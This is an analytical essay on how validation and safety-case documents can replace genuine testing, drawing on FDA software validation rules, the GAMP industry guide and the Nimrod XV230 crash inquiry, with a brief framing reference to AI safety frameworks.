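# When Assurance Paperwork Displaces Testing: FDA Software Validation and Frontier AI Safety Documents

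## What software validation and safety documents are meant to show

Companies whose products can injure people usually have to show outsiders that the products and the machinery that makes them are fit for use. They do this largely with documents. A medical device maker keeps validation files on the software that runs its factory. An aircraft operator may hold a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish a model card or system card with a model, describing its uses, limits and test results. Leading developers also publish frontier AI safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

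A software validation or safety document helps its reader when it results from work that could have found a fault. But a company can also produce one mainly because a reader expects it. Software validation under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules is a good case for studying this difference because the FDA has published its rules and its reasons for them.

### Validation and intended use

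Validating a system means showing that it is fit for the job someone relies on it to do. In regulated companies, the established practice of showing this for computer systems with documented evidence is called computer system validation (CSV). For many years, the legal definition of validation for device makers, given in the FDA's *Definitions* (2020), was confirmation, by examination and objective evidence, that the requirements "for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled".

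The same list defines verification more narrowly, as confirmation that specified requirements have been met. Suppose a specification calls for an alarm when a curing oven passes 200 degrees. A program that sounds the alarm at 200 degrees passes verification. But if the product spoils at 180 degrees, the program is unfit for its job, and validation should reveal this. For this reason, the FDA called validation "a step beyond verification" when it issued the rule in *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996).

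The FDA added the words "intended use" to the software requirement at the request of a commenter, who objected that the draft told manufacturers to validate software without saying for what. Other commenters had pointed out that most companies buy their software ready-made, and some wanted a less demanding requirement for it. The agency refused. A manufacturer that cannot obtain the source code must still run "black box" tests, giving the program inputs and checking its outputs, to confirm that it meets the company's needs.

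How much validation software needs depends more on how it is used than on which product it is. The FDA's current guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), describes a manufacturer that types the time and temperature readings of a curing process into a commercial spreadsheet. For this use, assessing the vendor and installing the software correctly may be enough. If the manufacturer also writes its own formula to calculate statistics from the readings and uses those statistics to monitor the process, it may have to do further validation, because a mistake in the formula could hide a bad batch.

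Software validation cannot be completed conclusively, as a proof can. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) acknowledges that a developer cannot test forever and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. It describes validation as largely a matter of developing a "level of confidence".

### Which software, and which duties

The software discussed here runs a device maker's production and quality system. It controls ovens and filling lines, prints labels, determines whether components pass inspection, routes complaints and keeps quality records. Software inside a pacemaker, or software that is itself a medical device, falls under separate design rules. The relevant intended use is therefore the software's job in the factory rather than the device's job in the patient. In a webinar on the FDA's draft guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and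 Quality System Software* (2022), a programme manager explained that the requirement did not cover email and accounting programs, though it would still be sensible for a company to check that they work.

The rule was 21 CFR 820.70(i), a paragraph of the Code of Federal Regulations. As published in the FDA's *Production and process controls* (2013), it applied to manufacturers that used computers in production or the quality system. They had to validate the software "for its intended use according to an established protocol", validate every software change before approving and issuing it, and document these validation activities and their results.

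The FDA defined "establish", as used in this passage, to mean define, document and implement, so a written protocol that staff did not follow did not satisfy the rule. The duty to document also implies that there is work to document.

Recall data support the duty to revalidate software after changes, although the data cover software in devices, not factory software. The FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of those 242, the defect was introduced by a change made after the software's first production and distribution. Because a small local edit can upset a distant part of a program, the agency wanted manufacturers to analyse the effect of each change on the whole system and retest the parts it might have disturbed.

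Paragraph 820.70(i) ceased to be in force on 2 February 2026, when the FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) took effect. The amendments replaced most of the regulation's text with a reference to ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices. The FDA judged the two sets of requirements "substantially similar" when taken as a whole. Device makers must still validate this software for its intended use, now under subclauses 4.1.6, 7.5.6 and 7.6 of the standard.

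### The test, the record and the claim

All these definitions rely on objective evidence, meaning recorded facts from testing, observation or measurement that a second person can check. Other safety regulators use the term in much the same way. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM 21.B.225(a) Objective evidence* defines it as a fact that someone has recorded or could record, and that rests on tests, measurements or observations another person can verify. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Objective evidence* reproduces the ISO definition and notes that audit evidence generally consists of records, statements of fact or other verifiable information. Auditors therefore mostly get their evidence from what engineers recorded when running the machine.

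It is important to distinguish the test, the record of the test and the claim someone draws from it. The FDA's 2026 guidance includes a sample record for an imaginary manufacturer that has built a spreadsheet to collect and graph data on nonconformances, which are products or parts that fail a requirement. A tester creates, reads, updates and deletes analyses in the spreadsheet. During an update, the tester types text into a field that needs a number, and the row shows an error. The manufacturer adds a rule so that the field accepts only numbers, and the spreadsheet passes a second round of testing.

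The test is what the tester did at the keyboard. The record lists the spreadsheet's version number, the objectives, the result for each, the error, the tester's name and the date. The claim is a single sentence stating that the spreadsheet is acceptable for its intended use.

The test, the record and the claim can fail independently. A tester may try only inputs that were bound to work. An honest and demanding test may leave a record too vague for anyone to repeat it, or a neat record may describe steps that nobody carried out. Even when the test and record are both sound, the claim can go beyond the evidence, for instance if the company keeps relying on the conclusion after moving to a later version of the spreadsheet.

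### Why regulators need documents

An inspector who trusted nobody would have to rerun every test, which is impractical and sometimes impossible, because the version the company tested three years ago may no longer exist. Inspectors also tend to arrive after a device is on the market. *FDA's Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a presentation to manufacturers (Masley-Joseph, 2026), lists seven types of device inspection, only one of which is a preapproval inspection. The others include routine surveillance, visits after a complaint and follow-ups to earlier enforcement.

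Once on site, inspectors examine only a sample of the quality system. At the same event, the FDA (2026) explained that inspectors use the manufacturer's own risk management documents to understand where a product could hurt someone. For most inspection types, they then examine at least one element in each of six areas of the quality system, such as change control, purchasing or production, and add more if they find something objectionable. Inspectors may therefore never see much of a company's validation work, and what they do see is mostly documents.

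The records are also useful within the company, so they are more than regulatory overhead. The FDA observed in 2002 that the people who maintain a program are often not the people who wrote it, so they depend on accurate documentation. Written requirements also give testers something to test against.

The regulation rests on a premise the FDA stated openly in 1996, that "adequate written procedures, which are implemented appropriately, will likely ensure" a safe and effective device. This depends mostly on the procedures being implemented appropriately. A reader can judge from the document whether a procedure is adequate, but mostly has to rely on more documents to know whether staff implement it appropriately.

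The agency also knew that people write differently for an inspector. Manufacturers asked it not to inspect their management reviews, in which senior managers periodically judge whether the quality system works. The FDA agreed not to read the reports of these reviews on routine inspections, because this might help keep them "complete and candid". It would still read the written procedures for the reviews, and it might require senior managers to certify in writing that the company had held the reviews as required. According to a guide from the consultancy The FDA Group, *QMSR Is Live, QSIT Is Gone*, the agency dropped this policy when the rules changed in 2026, and inspectors may now read management reviews and internal audits. Inspectors cannot tell a thorough review from an empty one without reading the report, but managers who expect them to read it have a reason to write more carefully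 and less frankly.

### Displacement

Displacement occurs when a company produces a document, and its reader accepts it, whether or not anyone ran a test that could have revealed a failure. The FDA has long held that testing alone seldom establishes that software is fit, and that validation also includes design reviews, code inspections and other analyses. "Test" here therefore covers any of these activities, provided it could have revealed a failure.

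To judge whether paperwork has displaced testing, a reviewer needs to know whether the file would have looked different if the system had been broken. Displacement can occur even when every signature is genuine and every statement is true. The file's length is not a reliable sign of it, because rigorous testing can produce a thousand pages and even a one-page file may have no testing behind it. Three questions help determine whether displacement has occurred.

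1. Could the activity have given a bad answer? Confirming that the supplier's manual is in the folder cannot reveal that the oven alarm is set 20 degrees too high. Heating the oven with a thermometer inside can.
2. Would a bad answer have changed the decision? If managers have already fixed the launch date and will sign in any event, a failed test leads to a more carefully worded explanation and nothing else.
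3. Did anyone check the system, and not only the file? A second reviewer who reads the same pages as the first can catch missing dates and contradictions, but not a test that never took place.

The FDA's hypothetical spreadsheet does well on the first two questions. Testing revealed an error, and the manufacturer changed the spreadsheet because of it. The record is thinner on the last question, since it names one tester and no one else. That is probably reasonable for a tool that only draws graphs, in a company that has separate inspections to stop bad products from leaving. It would be less reasonable for software that decides on its own which products to release. The FDA warned in 2002 that "self-validation is extremely difficult" and recommended independent evaluation where possible, especially for higher-risk uses.

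### A worked example with invented numbers

The following example uses invented figures to show how much a reader can lose when paperwork displaces testing. A reader is 80% confident that a system is fit for its use, which is like drawing one system at random from 1,000, of which 800 are fit and 200 are not.

Suppose first that the reader sees a clean validation file, one that is complete and signed, with no open items. Companies are good at producing clean files, so 98% of the fit systems have one, and so do 95% of the unfit ones. That makes 784 fit systems and 190 unfit ones, so about 80.5% of the 974 systems with clean files are fit. This is half a percentage point higher than the share among all systems.

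Now suppose the reader learns instead that the system has passed a demanding test, which 95% of fit systems pass but only 20% of unfit ones do. Then 760 fit systems and 40 unfit ones pass, so the reader's confidence that the system is fit rises to 95%.

| What the reader learns | Fit systems (of 800) | Unfit systems (of 200) | Confidence that the system is fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 800 | 200 | 80% |
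| The file is clean | 784 | 190 | about 80.5% |
| The system passed the test | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| The system failed the test | 40 | 160 | 20% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the rates for fit and unfit systems. A fit system is about 1.03 times (98/95) as likely as an unfit one to have a clean file, and 4.75 times (95/20) as likely to pass the test. Raising the clean-file rate for fit systems to 100% would barely strengthen the file as evidence, because 95% of unfit systems have clean files too.

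The same problem affects decisions. A regulator who rejected every system with a flawed file would turn away 10 unfit systems and 16 fit ones, and let 190 unfit ones through. Rejecting every system that failed the test would turn away 160 unfit systems and 40 fit ones, and let 40 unfit ones through.

In practice, a reader usually sees only a record of a pass, not the test itself. Suppose that half of the companies ran the test and recorded the result honestly, while the other half wrote "pass" without running it. The recorded passes now cover 780 fit systems and 120 unfit ones, so a recorded pass justifies about 87% confidence that a system is fit, compared with 95% if every company had run the test. If the two kinds of record look alike, someone has to find out which companies ran the test, because a closer reading of the records won't show it. A recorded pass from a company that ran the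 test still justifies 95% confidence, while one from a company that didn't leaves the reader at the original 80%.

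## 1983 to 2003: How the FDA's validation rules turned into sets of documents

The FDA's manufacturing rules have required device makers to validate their production software since 1978. Over the next 25 years, the agency published a series of guides on what validation involved. An industry group, working partly from the same ideas, turned validation into a standard package of documents.

### The 1983 inspection guide

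The FDA's *Computerized Systems in Drug Establishments* (1983) told inspectors what to look for in drug factories that had begun to use computers. Its glossary defined validation as "the assurance, through testing," that hardware or software gives the specified output for any given input. The agency wrote that a hardware validation programme "need not be elaborate" as long as it supported a high degree of confidence that the system would consistently do its job.

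The tests did have to be hard. Running a computer for an hour proved little if the factory would later run it continuously for 14 days. The FDA said companies should generally make at least three test runs. For software, it gave the example of a program that records which lots of an ingredient go into a batch but has room for only two. If workers use three, the program might combine the last two under one number, leaving the third lot out of the batch record. A tester who tried only one or two lots would miss the fault.

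The agency wanted specific records of these tests. A record that a printer "passes" was not enough unless it also gave the printing speed and how long the printer ran. If a vendor had done the testing, the vendor's certificate alone was inadequate. The drug company's own records did not need to be long, but they had to include the test protocol and general results.

The FDA also suggested ways for inspectors to check a computer's accuracy themselves, without relying on the company's paperwork. They could compare a sensor's reading with the figure on the screen, or go to the warehouse to see whether a lot was in the location recorded on the computer. They could also ask the company to run a calculation with a known answer.

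Even so, the guide treated hardware as equipment and software as records or written procedures, so the FDA's rules on keeping, reviewing and handing over records applied to computer programs. The agency restated this position in a formal policy, *CPG Sec. 425.100 Computerized Drug Processing; CGMP Applicability to Hardware and Software* (1987).

### The 1987 definition: "documented evidence"

The best-known definition of validation, from the FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987), is "establishing documented evidence which provides a high degree of assurance" that a process will consistently make a product that meets its specifications. This definition replaced testing, the source of assurance in the 1983 glossary, with documented evidence.

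The change in wording is easy to overstate, because the 1983 definition was about computers and the 1987 one about whole manufacturing processes, and the later guideline was at least as demanding about tests. Under it, a company should write a protocol stating what it would test and which results it would accept, then run the process repeatedly, including under the conditions most likely to make it fail. The agency preferred measured values to a list of passes, because measurements can show a process slipping out of control while its products still pass.

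The guideline's footnotes describe real failures in which a company's check could not have detected the fault. One manufacturer's heart valves met every specification for materials and dimensions, but machining had left microscopic scratches on the wire supports, which later fractured in use. Another company's insulin syringes looked clean on visual inspection, but silicone oil was clogging the needles. A drug maker relied on its water purifier's built-in indicator, which measured conductivity and could not detect bacteria, and its product became contaminated.

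The FDA also recommended that companies approve a process for routine use only after reviewing all the validation documentation. This was sensible, since the person approving the process could not have watched every test. But it also made the documentation the basis for the decision, so companies had a reason to make sure it looked complete.

### What the standard package contains

The 1987 guideline divided testing into stages called qualifications. Companies came to use three stages: installation, operational and performance qualification (IQ, OQ and PQ). The guideline did not define operational qualification, and it put tests of equipment at its operating limits under installation qualification.

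For computer systems, companies combined the three qualifications with a series of specifications and a final report. The table shows what each piece was meant to catch, using the earlier example of a curing oven whose product spoils at 180 degrees. The purposes of the specifications and the matrix largely follow the FDA's 2002 guidance, and the oven examples are invented.

| Piece | What it contains | Fault it should catch |
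|---|---|---|
| User requirements | What the company needs the system to do | A system that does the wrong job, because nobody wrote down that the product spoils at 180 degrees |
| Functional specification | How the system will respond to each input, including errors | A misunderstanding between user and supplier, such as what the oven does when a sensor fails |
| Design specification | The logic, data, hardware and alarms that will produce those responses | Improvised design decisions, such as a programmer choosing the alarm limit |
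| Traceability matrix | A table linking each requirement to the design and to a test | A requirement that nobody built or tested, or a feature that nobody requested |
| Installation qualification (IQ) | Checks that staff installed and configured the right components | An old version of the program, or a sensor connected to the wrong oven |
| Operational qualification (OQ) | Tests of each function across its operating range | An alarm that fails when two ovens overheat at once |
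| Performance qualification (PQ) | Repeated runs of the real process under production conditions | An oven that passes every functional test but still spoils the product |
| Summary report | Results compared with the acceptance criteria, and a conclusion | Release of a system with failed or unfinished tests |

Engineers often draw the package as a V, with the specifications going down the left side and the tests that check them going up the right. Operational qualification checks the system against the functional specification, and performance qualification checks it against the user requirements. An oven alarm wrongly specified at 200 degrees would therefore pass operational qualification if it sounded at 200. Performance qualification should reveal the error, provided that someone examines the cured product instead of only confirming that the alarm sounded.

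The order of the work matters too. As the FDA explained in 2002, a tester needs a predetermined expected result to judge the actual result objectively. If an engineer writes the specification by describing the finished program, the program will match the specification even if it is unfit for use.

### How GAMP spread the pattern

An industry guide called GAMP, originally short for Good Automated Manufacturing Practice, did much to spread the package. LIMSWiki's *Good Automated Manufacturing Practice* traces the guide to 1988, when two British software developers were working with Tony Margetts of ICI Pharmaceuticals. Factory systems were relying more on software and less on mechanical and electrical parts, and the three needed a way to validate them. They wrote a five-page document that mapped the qualification stages for equipment onto the stages of software development.

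*Happy 30th Anniversary to the GAMP® Community of Practice!* (Wyn, 2021) reports that several pivotal FDA inspections in the late 1980s and early 1990s persuaded Margetts and colleagues at other drug companies to form a group in 1991 to work out what regulators expected and how to comply. Tony Trill, a British medicines inspector, advised the group and suggested its name. *In Memoriam* (Wakeham, 2025) includes Margetts's recollection that managers objected to Trill's involvement. They asked why Margetts was talking to the inspectors, whom they called "the enemy."

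The group's first guide, released to members in 1994, was about suppliers. This focus probably helped the pattern spread, because a supplier could prepare much the same documents for all its customers, and customers could ask every supplier for them. Suppliers formed their own forum in 1995, which merged with GAMP in 1998. By then the guide filled two volumes. In 2001 the fourth version, GAMP 4, extended the guide from manufacturing to other regulated work, and Wyn writes that it quickly became the definitive source of good practice.

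GAMP sorted software into categories, so that a company could do less for a standard product than for a custom program. Still, the guide gave companies, suppliers and inspectors a common idea of what a validation file should contain, and a file missing one of the usual pieces would stand out.

### Electronic records bring in more systems

In March 1997 the FDA issued 21 CFR Part 11, which set out when it would accept electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. The agency was responding to requests from industry, according to BioPharm International's *21 CFR Part 11* (2004).

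Part 11 also required companies to validate the systems that held these records, to ensure that the systems were accurate and reliable and that users could detect invalid or altered records. A program that controlled no machine and made no decision about a product could now need validation because it stored a record that another FDA rule required.

After issuing the rule, the FDA published an enforcement policy and draft guidance on validation, time stamps, record maintenance and other subjects. Companies complained that some interpretations of the rule would raise their costs far beyond what anyone had expected when the FDA drafted it, and would discourage new technology without much benefit to public health.

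### The 2002 guidance was flexible

The FDA's General Principles of Software Validation, issued in January 2002, was much less prescriptive than the standard package. The FDA wrote that it had tried to find the least burdensome way for companies to comply, and invited them to propose an easier one.

It also told companies to match their effort to the risk. An automated milling machine might need very little testing if the manufacturer fully checked its output before release, while the controller of a sterilisation cycle might need extensive testing. Checking the output is a weaker safeguard for sterilisation because, as the FDA had noted in 1987, testing a sample cannot fully assure that the other items are sterile. A company that used only some functions of a commercial program needed to validate only those functions.

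For factory software, the FDA listed five things that a manufacturer should have on file:

- user requirements
- the validation protocol
- acceptance criteria
- test cases and their results
- a validation summary

This list appeared in Section 6 of the guidance. The FDA replaced that section in 2025, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS. The list did not include separate IQ, OQ and PQ documents. The FDA said that using these terms was one of many legitimate ways to organise testing at the user's site, but it warned that software professionals might not understand them and avoided them in the rest of the guidance.

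The FDA wrote that a good test case has a high probability of exposing an error, and that "a successful test is one that finds an error". If testing finds no errors, the software may be sound, or "it may mean the testing was superficial". Testing only normal, valid inputs is not enough. Even good testing is usually insufficient by itself, so the FDA also wanted developers to prevent errors.

Among the device recalls described earlier, changes made after release caused 79% of those the FDA attributed to software. Validation before release could not have caught these defects because they did not yet exist. The FDA therefore wanted companies to rerun tests the software had already passed whenever they changed it. The FDA did not report how many of these changes had a complete validation file, so the figures don't measure how effective documented validation was.

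The guidance also gave companies reasons to write more. It listed typical tasks for each stage of software development and let developers leave out those that did not suit their project, but it asked them to document which tasks were appropriate and which were not. The FDA also wanted the documentation to show that the company had successfully completed its validation plans and procedures, a standard that a company could meet with a plan made up of easy tests.

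### The 2003 retreat on electronic records

In February 2003 the FDA withdrew its draft guidance and enforcement policy on Part 11. The final replacement guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), kept the rule in force but applied it to fewer records. While the agency reconsidered the rule, it would not enforce Part 11's own requirements for validation, audit trails (logs of who changed a record and when), record retention and copying.

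Many companies welcomed the change, according to Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *The End of the 21 CFR Part 11 Controversy and Confusion?* (2003). Device makers still had to validate production and quality software under a separate requirement. Companies could do less validation, but that choice also needed supporting documents. The FDA recommended that they base their approach on "a justified and documented risk assessment". It also suggested that they document which of their records fell under Part 11, and whether staff relied on the electronic or the paper version.

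The FDA's statements about word processors show why a cautious company might have hesitated to skip validation. In 2003 the FDA wrote that validation would not be important for a word processor used only to write standard operating procedures. Twenty months earlier, it had listed word processors among the programs that device makers need to validate if they use them in their quality systems, though it added that the approach could vary widely. The two statements can be reconciled, since the later one concerned Part 11 and the earlier one allowed very light validation. But a quality manager could avoid arguing the point with an inspector by writing another validation file.

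### Flexible guidance and rigid practice

By 2003, at least one engineer thought validation had gone wrong. In *Computer Systems Validation*, an article in the journal of the society that publishes GAMP, Uzzaman (2003) wrote that a "compliance-driven approach" was widely prevalent in the pharmaceutical industry. Companies often treated any activity beyond writing detailed specifications and running qualification tests as compliance overhead. They could also produce so many documents before anyone had a prototype to compare them with that reviews became less effective.

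Uzzaman's most serious observation was that companies often did not define and approve their specifications until the system had reached its final form, which removed the controls that made the method valuable. A file assembled this way would contain every expected document, and the tests would match the specifications, but the specifications would have come too late to stop anyone from building the wrong system. Uzzaman was arguing for a different approach and gave no figures, so the article is evidence that people in the industry knew about the problem, but it doesn't establish how common the problem was.

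FDA warning letters from the time help to explain the attention to paperwork. BioPharm International's *Prepare Your Computer System for Inspection* (2005) reviews letters from 2003 and 2004. One company's validation forms were incomplete and lacked the signatures of the people who had done or reviewed the work. Another company had no record that it had validated a spreadsheet used in preparing reagents. None of the quoted passages describes a program giving a wrong result. The inspectors may still have been right to object, since a missing record can mean a missing test. One letter cited a company for failing "to perform or document" its checks on software changes, so the company may have skipped the checks or only failed to record them.

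The FDA's published advice therefore let companies choose their own methods, do little validation of low-risk software and organise the work without IQ, OQ and PQ. The agency did insist on testing that was likely to find errors. Yet many companies kept to a fixed set of documents, and some wrote the specifications too late for the tests to expose flaws in the design.

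## 2006 to 2020: The Nimrod crash and research on safety paperwork

No documented accident supported Uzzaman's complaint about validation in the drug industry, but one soon occurred in British military aviation, when a Nimrod aircraft crashed. An inquiry found that engineers and officials had listed the hazard that later destroyed the aircraft, failed to assess it properly and signed off the work anyway.

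### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in flight. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute of the first warnings, and a few minutes later a Harrier pilot reported that it had exploded. All 14 people on board died. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

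The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister specialising in aviation, to examine how the RAF and its suppliers had assured themselves that the aircraft was safe. He published his review in October 2009. According to its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had ignited on a hot-air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The manufacturers had created the danger in three stages, by fitting the cross-feed duct in about 1969, adding a supplementary conditioning pack in about 1979 and installing permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

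Some doubt remains about the physical cause. Enemy forces near the crash site cut the examination short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source. The coroner reached a different finding. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

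### How hazard H73 got through

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. These were meant to identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

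BAE Systems listed the risk of a fire at the duct as hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. It left 40% of all the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and H73 was in both. For many of the open hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. Its customer, the MOD team, could have found out by reading the reports, but it had given the project to a relatively junior person and did not read them carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session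 on a warm afternoon".

The MOD team then rated H73, one of the outstanding hazards, "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". George Baber, who led the team, later said that it had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable". He told the inquest that a higher grade would have warranted further action, Army Technology reported.

The team also had a warning in November 2004, when the SCP duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Nobody considered what the rupture meant for the other aircraft or for the safety case, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an account by a former specialist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

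All these steps rested on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a design flaw had, to invent a figure, a 2% chance each year of destroying an aircraft somewhere in the fleet, there would still be about a 55% chance (0.98^30) of going 30 years without such a loss. The Nimrod's risk also changed over time, because the aircraft were ageing, the RAF was flying them harder, and the refuelling equipment had been in place for only part of the 30 years.

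The Nimrod safety case is a clear example of displacement, but unlike the clean validation file described earlier, it had visible gaps. BAE Systems' analysis showed that much of the work remained to be done, but this made no difference because the people approving the document had not read it properly. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, who knew the aircraft best, took no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

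Published cost figures cover two different safety cases. Aerossurance puts the original at £400,000, which is consistent with Haddon-Cave's recollection that the manufacturer took four years and charged "several hundred thousand pounds". Human Factors 101 reports more than £3 million in consultancy fees for "Nimrod Safety Case 2", which appears to be a replacement prepared after the crash.

### The faults Haddon-Cave found, and his remedies

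Haddon-Cave listed 12 shortcomings in military safety cases generally. He said the documents were long, repetitive and hard to understand, partly because consultants needed to justify their invoices and wanted a report with a "thud factor". For older aircraft, authors often did what he called archaeology, collecting design and compliance documents from decades earlier instead of examining the aircraft's current state.

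He wanted the MOD to keep safety cases, which he later called "invaluable" when properly used, but to rename them "Risk Cases" and make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The table sets his recommendations beside the faults they appear to address.

| Fault | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Excessive length and repetition | One concise Risk Case for each aircraft type, backed by a single risk register |
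| Obscure language | Make it accessible and easy to understand |
| As much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones, and costs out of proportion to the risk | Make it proportionate |
| Routine outsourcing to consultants who may never have seen the aircraft | Bring the work in-house, under the regulator and the armed services |
| Too little input from operators and maintainers | Give front-line staff a major role |
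| Reliance on old design documents, ignoring the effects of age | Address the problems of ageing aircraft directly |
| Writing for compliance only, and arguing that the aircraft is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe | Call the document a Risk Case, and have it confirm that risks are managed |
| Documents left on the shelf once finished | Maintain the Risk Case throughout the aircraft's life |

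The remaining fault was that auditors checked how a safety case had been produced, not whether it was right. Lord Cullen had heard the same complaint at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began. A former railway inspector told him that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. An assistant chief inspector of railways said that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and Cullen noted that safety cases tended to become bureaucratic. People in British safety regulation therefore knew about most of these faults before anyone signed off the Nimrod's safety case.

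The accounting scholar Michael Power had described the problem more generally in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and organisations rearranged themselves to be easy to audit. An auditor of this kind could have confirmed that the Nimrod had a hazard log, an independent adviser and a signed safety case without learning whether the duct could start a fire.

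The government accepted almost all of the review's recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). In December 2009 the defence secretary announced a new military aviation authority and changes to airworthiness management and the MOD's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The authority began work in April 2010. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, added an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings to its guide for inspectors.

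The new name appears not to have caught on. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a later military manual, still calls the document an "Air System Safety Case" and defines it as an argument that the aircraft is safe to operate and being operated safely. Other remedies have lasted better. Once an aircraft is in service, the person accountable for flying it owns the safety case, and the manual warns that the reasoning behind an argument diagram matters more than the diagram.

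### How much one accident can prove

The crash shows that displacement can occur in work that lives depend on, even with experienced engineers, an independent adviser and formal approval. The evidence about the paperwork is strong because Haddon-Cave could compare the reports with what people did at the handover. His review was not a statutory public inquiry, and it was based in MOD premises with some staff seconded from the ministry. However, Pennington judged in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the review's conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about its independence.

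Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risks and so prevented the loss. The first claim is convincing, since H73 was already on the list. The second is harder to establish because it also depends on what the MOD would have done about a more serious rating. It would have needed to modify the aircraft, stop using the refuelling equipment or ground the fleet, at a time when it needed Nimrods in Afghanistan and Iraq.

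The paperwork was also only one of several causes. In The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave called organisational pressures and failures "a significant causal factor". The MOD's logistics organisation was reorganising repeatedly while trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and delays to the Nimrod's replacement kept the old aircraft flying. In 1998 an airworthiness team had warned of falling experience and of the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, but officials dismissed its report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". These pressures, which a better safety case template would not have removed, help explain why the MOD team gave the safety case so little attention.

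A single accident cannot show how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of the MOD's other safety cases, but that finding does not show how many of them had missed a serious danger. Inquiries also give a skewed sample, because governments hold them after aircraft crash, not after an engineer working on a safety case notices a badly placed pipe and has it moved.

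### The dispute over safety cases

In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a professor of safety engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a critique of safety cases that drew heavily on the Nimrod. One of her main concerns was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. People who write safety cases are especially prone to it because they start with the conclusion that the system is safe and then assemble support for it. Leveson also pointed out that there had been few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work.

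Haddon-Cave had a similar worry about goal structuring notation, a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. An engineer puts a claim such as "the system is safe" at the top, divides it into smaller claims and links each to evidence. Haddon-Cave warned that such a diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and said some he had seen were yards long. Tim Kelly, who helped develop the modern methods for safety cases at the University of York, had warned in 2008 that colourful diagrams could make people overconfident. He said the "biggest bear-trap" was treating the document, rather than a compelling safety argument, as the goal.

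Peter Wilkinson defended safety cases in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review that takes its title from Leveson's paper. He was then advising the US Chemical Safety Board on its investigation of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster. He had also helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, so he knew the subject well but was defending a system he had worked on.

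Wilkinson accepted that confirmation bias was a real danger, but argued that a capable regulator must therefore challenge each safety case rigorously, as he said regulators did in the British and Australian offshore industries. The Nimrod crash does not refute this, because QinetiQ was advising the same MOD team whose safety case it was meant to check, and so was in a weaker position than a regulator with the power to reject it. But on Wilkinson's view, the value of a safety case depends on whether someone outside the project has the skill, time and authority to find fault with it.

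He also argued that prescriptive rules, the usual alternative, have the same weakness. A regulator who tells companies exactly what to install is in effect claiming that compliance will make them safe, which is no easier to prove. Rules work better for a fleet of similar machines under one operator, such as US nuclear submarines, than for offshore platforms, which differ in design, equipment and ownership.

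Leveson and Wilkinson disagreed most sharply about accident rates. Leveson had written that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. But the data he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime started, so they could not show whether safety improved at that point.

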